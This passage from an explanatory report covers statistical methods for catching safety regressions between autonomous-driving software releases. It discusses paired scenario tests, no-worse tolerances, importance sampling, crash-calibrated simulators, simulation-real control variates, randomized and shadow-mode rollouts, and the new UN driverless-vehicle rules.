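A tester can run both releases on the same scenes and count the flips, which are scenes that one release passes and the other fails. Scenes that both pass or both fail don't show whether the new release is worse. In the running example, the old release fails at one worker's sign in 200 and the new one at one in 50. If each release meets different signs, it takes about 690 encounters per release to notice the increase. If both meet the same signs, and the new release fails wherever the old one did and at some others too, about 450 scenes are enough. They would produce about seven flips from pass to fail and none the other way. Even five would be suspicious, because if flips in either direction were equally likely, all five would be from pass to fail only once in 32 times.

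Pairing saves more scenes in categories where both releases fail often. If the failure rate rises from 10% to 12%, detecting the increase with separate samples would take about 3,000 scenes for each release. If both releases run on the same scenes, and 3% of those scenes change from pass to fail while 1% change from fail to pass, about 600 scenes are enough.

The tester also has to report each category separately. In the Bench2Drive results that Fang and colleagues compiled, a model called GeRo-Qwen2.5VL succeeded on 57.8% of routes, compared with 75.45% for their own TrajWAM. But on emergency braking, GeRo-Qwen2.5VL scored 83.1% and TrajWAM scored 65%.

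Pairing reduces noise, but it can't correct a simulator's errors. If the simulated road worker holds no sign, both releases drive on and the comparison shows no difference.

### How much worse is too much?

Once a company has results by category, it can set a no-worse limit, which is the largest decline it will accept in a critical category. Wu (2026), in *From Proxy Learning to Driving Decisions*, writes such a rule as two conditions:

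change in total score ≥ *η*, and change in each critical score ≥ −*ε*

Here *η* is the smallest overall gain worth having and *ε* is the tolerated loss. Wu compared two versions of a planner on the same 12,146 NAVSIM scenes. The new version scored 0.0004 higher overall, with a 95% interval from −0.0018 to 0.0028, so it could easily be no better. It made more progress and stayed on the road more often. But its collision score fell slightly, and the share of scenes in which it kept a safe time to collision fell from 96.3% to 95.5%, a net loss of about 95 scenes. Chance is unlikely to explain that loss, which would be about three standard errors even if the two versions had come too close in entirely different scenes.

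Wu's rule would approve the new version only if the tolerance were at least 0.0078 and the required gain no more than 0.0004. These figures come from parts of a score rather than scenario categories, but the rule works the same way for both.

With 12,146 scenes, a tester can measure a change of less than one percentage point. Most categories have far fewer scenes, and strict limits on them block good releases. Suppose a company has ten critical categories with 100 scenes each and rejects any release that fails more scenes than its predecessor in any category. If the new release is exactly as good as the old one, but in each category an average of two scenes change from pass to fail and two from fail to pass by chance, it has a 60% chance of passing any one category and a 0.6% chance of passing all ten. If the new release is better in every category, with an average of two scenes changing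 to a pass and one to a fail, the company would still reject it about 87% of the time.

Requiring statistical proof makes this harder. If the company wants to be 95% sure that a category hasn't got worse by more than one percentage point, an equally good release tested on 100 scenes would pass only about 10% of the time. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 2,500 scenes.

The company could instead block a release only when there is clear evidence of harm. That rule lets through bad releases as well as good ones. With 100 scenes of the worker's sign, it would detect the fourfold rise in failures only about 2% of the time.

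The company could reasonably compromise by keeping strict limits for a few categories in which failures are severe and generating many more scenes for those. It should choose the tolerances before it sees results and recheck failures on new scenes. It should also limit retests, because a bad release with a 10% chance of passing each attempt has a 65% chance of passing at least once in ten. Wu screened 432 configurations of one planner and found four with a positive average gain, but none of the four improved on both halves of the test scenes in both training runs.

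### Testing rare situations more often than they occur

A test can include far more rare situations than real driving does and still estimate the rate on the road. The method is called importance sampling, and it gives each result a weight that undoes the oversampling:

estimated failure rate = average of *f*(*x*) × *p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)

For each tested situation *x*, *f* is 1 if the car fails and 0 if it doesn't, *p* is the probability of that situation on the road, and *q* is its probability in the test. In the running example, rare situations make up 2% of road miles. Suppose the company makes them half of a million test miles:

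| | Weight | Old release's failures | New release's failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 ordinary miles | 0.98 / 0.5 = 1.96 | 5 | 4 |
| 500,000 rare miles | 0.02 / 0.5 = 0.04 | 50 | 125 |
| Weighted total | | 11.80 | 12.84 |

The weighted totals match the true road rates, and the increase from 50 to 125 is clear. A million miles in the normal mix would have produced about two rare failures with the old release and five with the new one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

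These totals are noisier than they would be after a million miles of normal driving, because each ordinary failure now counts almost double. For estimating the total alone, the best share of rare miles would be only about 6% for the old release and 10% for the new one. A company that cares about both questions has to compromise on that share or run two tests.

The weights are also only correct if the company knows how common each situation is on the road. If it believes that rare situations make up 1% of driving instead of 2%, the same failures give totals of 10.90 and 10.42, and the new release looks 4% better. More test miles wouldn't correct this error. Weighting also can't account for situations that the test never includes.

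### Simulators tuned to crash records

In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) at the University of Michigan built importance sampling into whole simulated trips. They simulated traffic on a virtual copy of Mcity, the university's test track. Each simulated driver has a small chance of failing to notice other cars, traffic lights or signs. The team adjusted those chances to match five years of Michigan crash records, and the simulated human drivers then had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the records.

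To speed up the test, the simulator finds moments when another vehicle could cause a crash and makes the most dangerous vehicle's risky moves up to 3,000 times as likely, with a cap so that crashes don't become too frequent. If a driver would normally pull out in front of the tested car once in a million chances, and the simulator raises that to 3,000 in a million, a resulting crash counts as 1/3,000 of a crash.

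The team tested Autoware, an open-source driving system, for about 3,500 laps and estimated 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. *TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes the same simulator and reports 4.16 crashes per thousand miles from about 6,000 test episodes, or roughly 2,000 times the human rate. Much of the difference between the two ratios comes from the human crash rate used, which was 3.00 per million miles in the first comparison and 1.86 in the second.

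Both papers report 936 hours of running time, so their crash rates may come from overlapping runs with different exclusions. Liu and colleagues, for example, left out episodes in which the car got stuck. At either rate, Autoware is clearly far more dangerous than a human driver in this simulator. But a 38% gap between two estimates for the same software would matter a great deal when comparing two releases.

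The method can also miss regressions for other reasons. In both studies, the researchers gave Autoware the exact position of everything instead of having it interpret camera images, so the tests could not catch it misreading a road worker's sign. The simulator also uses a model of human driving to predict which moves will endanger the tested car. A human would stop for the worker, so the simulator may rate the lorry backing out as low-risk and not make that situation more common.

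Still, the continuous traffic exposed a fault that nobody had listed. When another car edged into a small roundabout at a particular moment, Autoware changed its path and then stayed stuck. Its developers fixed the problem after the team reported it.

Liu and colleagues combined these trips with what they call a driver licensing test, which has 723 cases across 14 known scenarios. A case's difficulty depends on how hard the car must brake, and the car fails the case if it collides in any of three attempts. Autoware passed 69% of the cases, but it passed every case in only 6 of the 14 scenarios. It passed all 50 cases with a pedestrian on a crosswalk but failed 26 of the 33 in which the pedestrian crossed elsewhere. A company could use the licensing test to compare releases directly because it keeps the scenarios separate.

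Matching crash records matters because simulators based only on ordinary driving can get rare behaviour badly wrong. In *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied how far real vehicles' acceleration strays from a model's predictions. A bell curve understated the frequency of the most extreme deviations by a factor of about 71,000 on average, while a curve with a heavier tail came within about 12%. A company that used the bell curve for the probabilities in its importance weights would treat some real dangers as practically impossible.

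The simulator's match with crash records is weaker evidence than it looks because the Michigan team tuned the simulator to match them. Crash records also describe how human drivers behave around other humans, so they don't show how often a lorry driver would hit a robotaxi that ignored a stop sign.

Another approach is to build a library of realistic crashes. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduced CrashSim, which starts from an ordinary recorded scene, picks a plausible type of conflict using US crash statistics, and finds a similar real crash to guide the simulated vehicles. In earlier generators, the other driver often kept accelerating into the tested car. CrashSim's drivers brake in response to danger, as people usually do, so the tested planner has a more realistic chance to avoid the crash.

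Tests on more than 4,000 crashes and near-crashes created with CrashSim showed clearer differences between five planners than tests on ordinary recordings did. A library like this can provide enough scenes in a critical category for a paired test. To estimate a crash rate, the company still has to work out how often each scene would occur per million miles. The library's mix of crash types also comes from human driving, so failures peculiar to automated cars could be missing.

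### Combining simulated and real drives

Simulated drives are plentiful but may be wrong, and real drives are right but scarce. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, combine them with a statistical technique called control variates. They take a small number of real drives, simulate the same drives, and then simulate many more:

estimate = real average − *β* × (simulated average for the same drives − simulated average for the extra drives)

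If the real drives happened to be unusually easy, their simulated versions will look easier than the extra simulations, and the formula corrects the real average by some of that difference. The number *β* depends on how closely simulated and real results agree. If they don't agree at all, *β* is zero and the estimate uses only the real data.

With *n* real drives, *k* extra simulations and a correlation of *ρ* between real and simulated results, the variance of the estimate is:

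(variance of a single real result / *n*) × (1 − *ρ*² × *k* / (*k* + *n*))

In the main driving test, the team had 138 pairs of real and simulated episodes at intersections and 781 extra simulations. The real and simulated distances to the nearest vehicle had a correlation of 0.995. Adding the simulations cut the variance of the estimate by 82.9%, making it about as precise as an estimate from 807 real episodes alone. NVIDIA's claim of a reduction of up to 83% seems to come from this result. In a separate test with a four-legged robot, the correlation was only 0.07 and the variance hardly changed.

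The method is much safer than trusting the simulator alone, and it could save a company a lot of road testing. But Luo and colleagues measured two things that every drive produces, the distance to the nearest vehicle and the distance from the centre of the lane, whereas most drives produce no failure. If a car fails once in 1,000 intersections, there is an 87% chance that 138 real episodes contain no failures, and the company then can't tell whether simulated failures predict real ones. Even with enough data, the benefit might be small. If the simulator reproduced half of the real failures and invented an equal number of false ones, the correlation between simulated and real failures would be about 0.5, and the variance of the estimate would fall by no more than a quarter.

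All the paired drives also came from one version of the driving software. A strong correlation for the old release doesn't guarantee one for the new release, especially if the new one makes a mistake that the simulator can't reproduce. Luo and colleagues say they studied averages and left rare, severe outcomes to other methods, so their results don't show that Sim2Val can detect a regression in a rare category.

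### Drawing lots for the new release

The simplest way to avoid misleading results from an early fleet is to choose its cars at random. Within each city, a robotaxi company could randomly assign the new release to some cars and run the old one in the rest during the same weeks. The two groups would face nearly the same streets, weather and passengers. If seven cars reached a badly marked lane closure on one night, as happened to Waymo in May 2026, the closure would probably test both releases.

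Tesla could randomise the order in which owners receive an update, but owners would still choose when to switch it on. Tesla could therefore compare all crashes, including those during manual driving, between owners who had received the update and owners who had not. If the new release led people to use FSD on harder streets or made them less attentive, the comparison would include those effects. It would need more miles, because crashes unrelated to FSD would add noise.

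Random assignment makes the groups comparable, but only for the places and seasons in the trial. A company also needs to stratify the trial by setting aside a share of it for each important condition, such as snow, freeways, night driving and school hours. A release planned for August would need test miles driven after schools reopened, even if that delayed the rollout.

These methods don't reduce the mileage needed to detect a change in rare failures, which can be tens of millions of miles. The company also has to keep the old release running and, to get a careful random sample, deliberately send some cars with untested software to difficult places.

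Waymo's published approach gives more weight to limiting that risk. According to Favarò and colleagues, the company divides a release's permitted mileage among cities based partly on where the technology is mature and where its performance is uncertain. If the uncertain places get fewer miles, fewer people are exposed to a possible fault, but the company also learns less about the conditions it understands least. Their paper describes gradual rollouts and extra monitoring, but no random assignment.

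### Correcting for an unusual early fleet

If a company can't choose its early fleet at random, it can reweight the results. In the earlier example, rare situations made up 1% of the early fleet's miles and 2% of the public's. The company can apply the public's weights to the failure rates it measured:

0.98 × 8 + 0.02 × 250 = 12.84

This replaces the misleading early figure of 10.42. But each failure in a rare situation in the early fleet now counts twice, so a few chance events can change the result a lot. After a million early miles, the company would expect only 2.5 such failures with the new release.

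Reweighting can only correct for differences that the company recorded. A company could adjust for rain and road type and still get a biased estimate because the first owners were more attentive. In Opower's energy trials, adjusting for detailed household data made one of the two forecasts worse.

If the early fleet never encounters a category, the formula has no failure rate for it. Suppose the rare 2% is driving in snow and the trial takes place in summer. Leaving snow out gives a total of 8 failures per million miles. Assuming that the new release fails in snow as often as the old one did gives 9.84, but if its rate in snow is actually 250, the total is 12.84. The early data are equally consistent with all three totals. As before, a rate above 198 in snow would cancel the gain, but the company needs test results from snow to find out whether the rate is that high.

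### Running the new release silently

A company can also run the new release in a car without letting it drive, which engineers often call shadow mode. Both releases receive the car's sensor data, but only the old one controls the car. Software records what the new release would have done and flags where that differs from what the old one did.

Silent running exposes the new release to real situations at their real frequencies, without putting the public at risk from its mistakes. If a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and a car meets a worker's stop sign every 5,000 miles, the new release would encounter about 800 signs a week. It would plan to drive past about 16 of them, while the old release would drive past about four. That difference would be enough to notice the regression within a week if the software recorded every encounter and reviewers could tell which release was right.

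That last condition is hard to meet. If the two releases disagreed once every ten miles, reviewers would have to check 400,000 disagreements a week, most of them harmless differences in speed or position. The cars must also run two models at once, and older vehicles may lack the computing power.

Silent running is a large open-loop test, so it can't show where the new release's small errors would have led. A plan to drive on might also have changed half a second later. But some faults should be easy to see. At a stopped school bus, the August release would have planned to drive on while the previous release kept the car stopped, and it would probably have kept that plan for several seconds. Waymo hasn't said whether it ran the August release this way.

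### Police, bus cameras and fire crews

Outsiders can find failures that a company has no metric for. A fire crew, for example, will remember a robotaxi that blocked its engine. These reports, like the footage from Austin's bus cameras, seldom include the encounters that went well, but a company can count how often each release met a stopped bus or an emergency scene.

Comparing two independent sources can also give an estimate of how many violations both missed. Suppose a company's own monitoring finds 20 illegal passes, police cite 12, and 8 appear on both lists. The company then found two-thirds of the passes that police cited. If it also found two-thirds of the passes that police missed, there were about 30 in total, and six are on neither list. The true number is probably higher, because a blatant violation is more likely to appear on both lists than a subtle one.

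These reports arrive only once the release is on public roads. They work best as a check on the company's monitoring during an early rollout, when there is still time to withdraw the release. For that, cities need a direct way to report events to the company, with the time and place, so engineers can match each event to a release.

### What Waymo's criteria and the UN rules require

Waymo's twelve criteria include several of these ideas. The company sets its targets before each round of evaluation, which makes it harder to adjust them to suit the result. Its reports on simulated conflicts also list which scenarios testers carried over from earlier releases and which are new, according to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022). After launch, Waymo checks its predictions against road data.

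One criterion deals with situations that nobody has listed. Testers assess how well they cover scenarios with a high potential for injury, and may also look at how quickly they are still discovering new ones. In the earlier example of 1,000 equally common hazards, about 90 kinds would come up exactly once in 100 encounters. Dividing 90 by 100 gives a standard estimate of the chance that the next hazard will be of a new kind, 90%, which is almost exactly right here. A falling discovery rate would suggest that fewer undiscovered hazards remain, as long as the company keeps testing in conditions like those on the road.

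The criteria include no published limit on how much worse a new release may perform than the previous one in each category. A release could fall from far above a category's minimum score to just above it and still pass. Waymo compares predicted collision rates and also reviews other measures of progress between releases, but Favarò and colleagues describe those other measures as informative rather than as formal criteria. Without the numerical targets, outsiders can't judge how large a regression Waymo would accept.

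Existing rules in Europe set a general safety standard. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* (2025) examined EU Regulation 2022/1426, on fully automated vehicles, and UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping. Both define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk and use human driving as the baseline. The EU regulation gives accident statistics as an example of how to measure this. A company could meet such a standard on average while its newest release drove worse than the previous one at roadworks.

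On 24 June 2026, the UN forum that harmonises vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must present a safety case, a structured argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk. They may use simulation as evidence if they have validated it. UN News (2026) adds that virtual tools must meet strict credibility criteria. It also reports that manufacturers need audited safety management for the system's whole life and must keep monitoring and reporting its performance on the road.

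These requirements address two of the main problems: simulators that don't match reality and faults that appear only after launch. Their effect will depend largely on how narrowly regulators interpret "credible". A simulator can be accurate for cars cutting in and useless for hand-held signs, so a company should have to validate it for each critical category. One way is to stage situations from each category on a closed course and check whether each release behaves as it did in simulation.

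In March 2026, Japan's representative told the forum that the regulators' drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. That approach seems sensible because the technology changes every few months and developers could tune their software to a fixed list of scenes. It also means that the manufacturer proposes the categories and tolerances, and an auditor has to notice if an important one is missing.

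*Toward a Harmonized Approach*, a 2025 paper on safety arguments for automated vehicles, recommends separate criteria for overall performance and for individual scenarios, along with an argument about the remaining risk from unknown scenarios. An auditor could use the separate criteria to ask for results by scenario even when overall performance has improved. Reports from the road would make regressions easier to find if they included the software release and the number of similar encounters that went safely. NHTSA had to request both from Waymo after the school-bus incidents.
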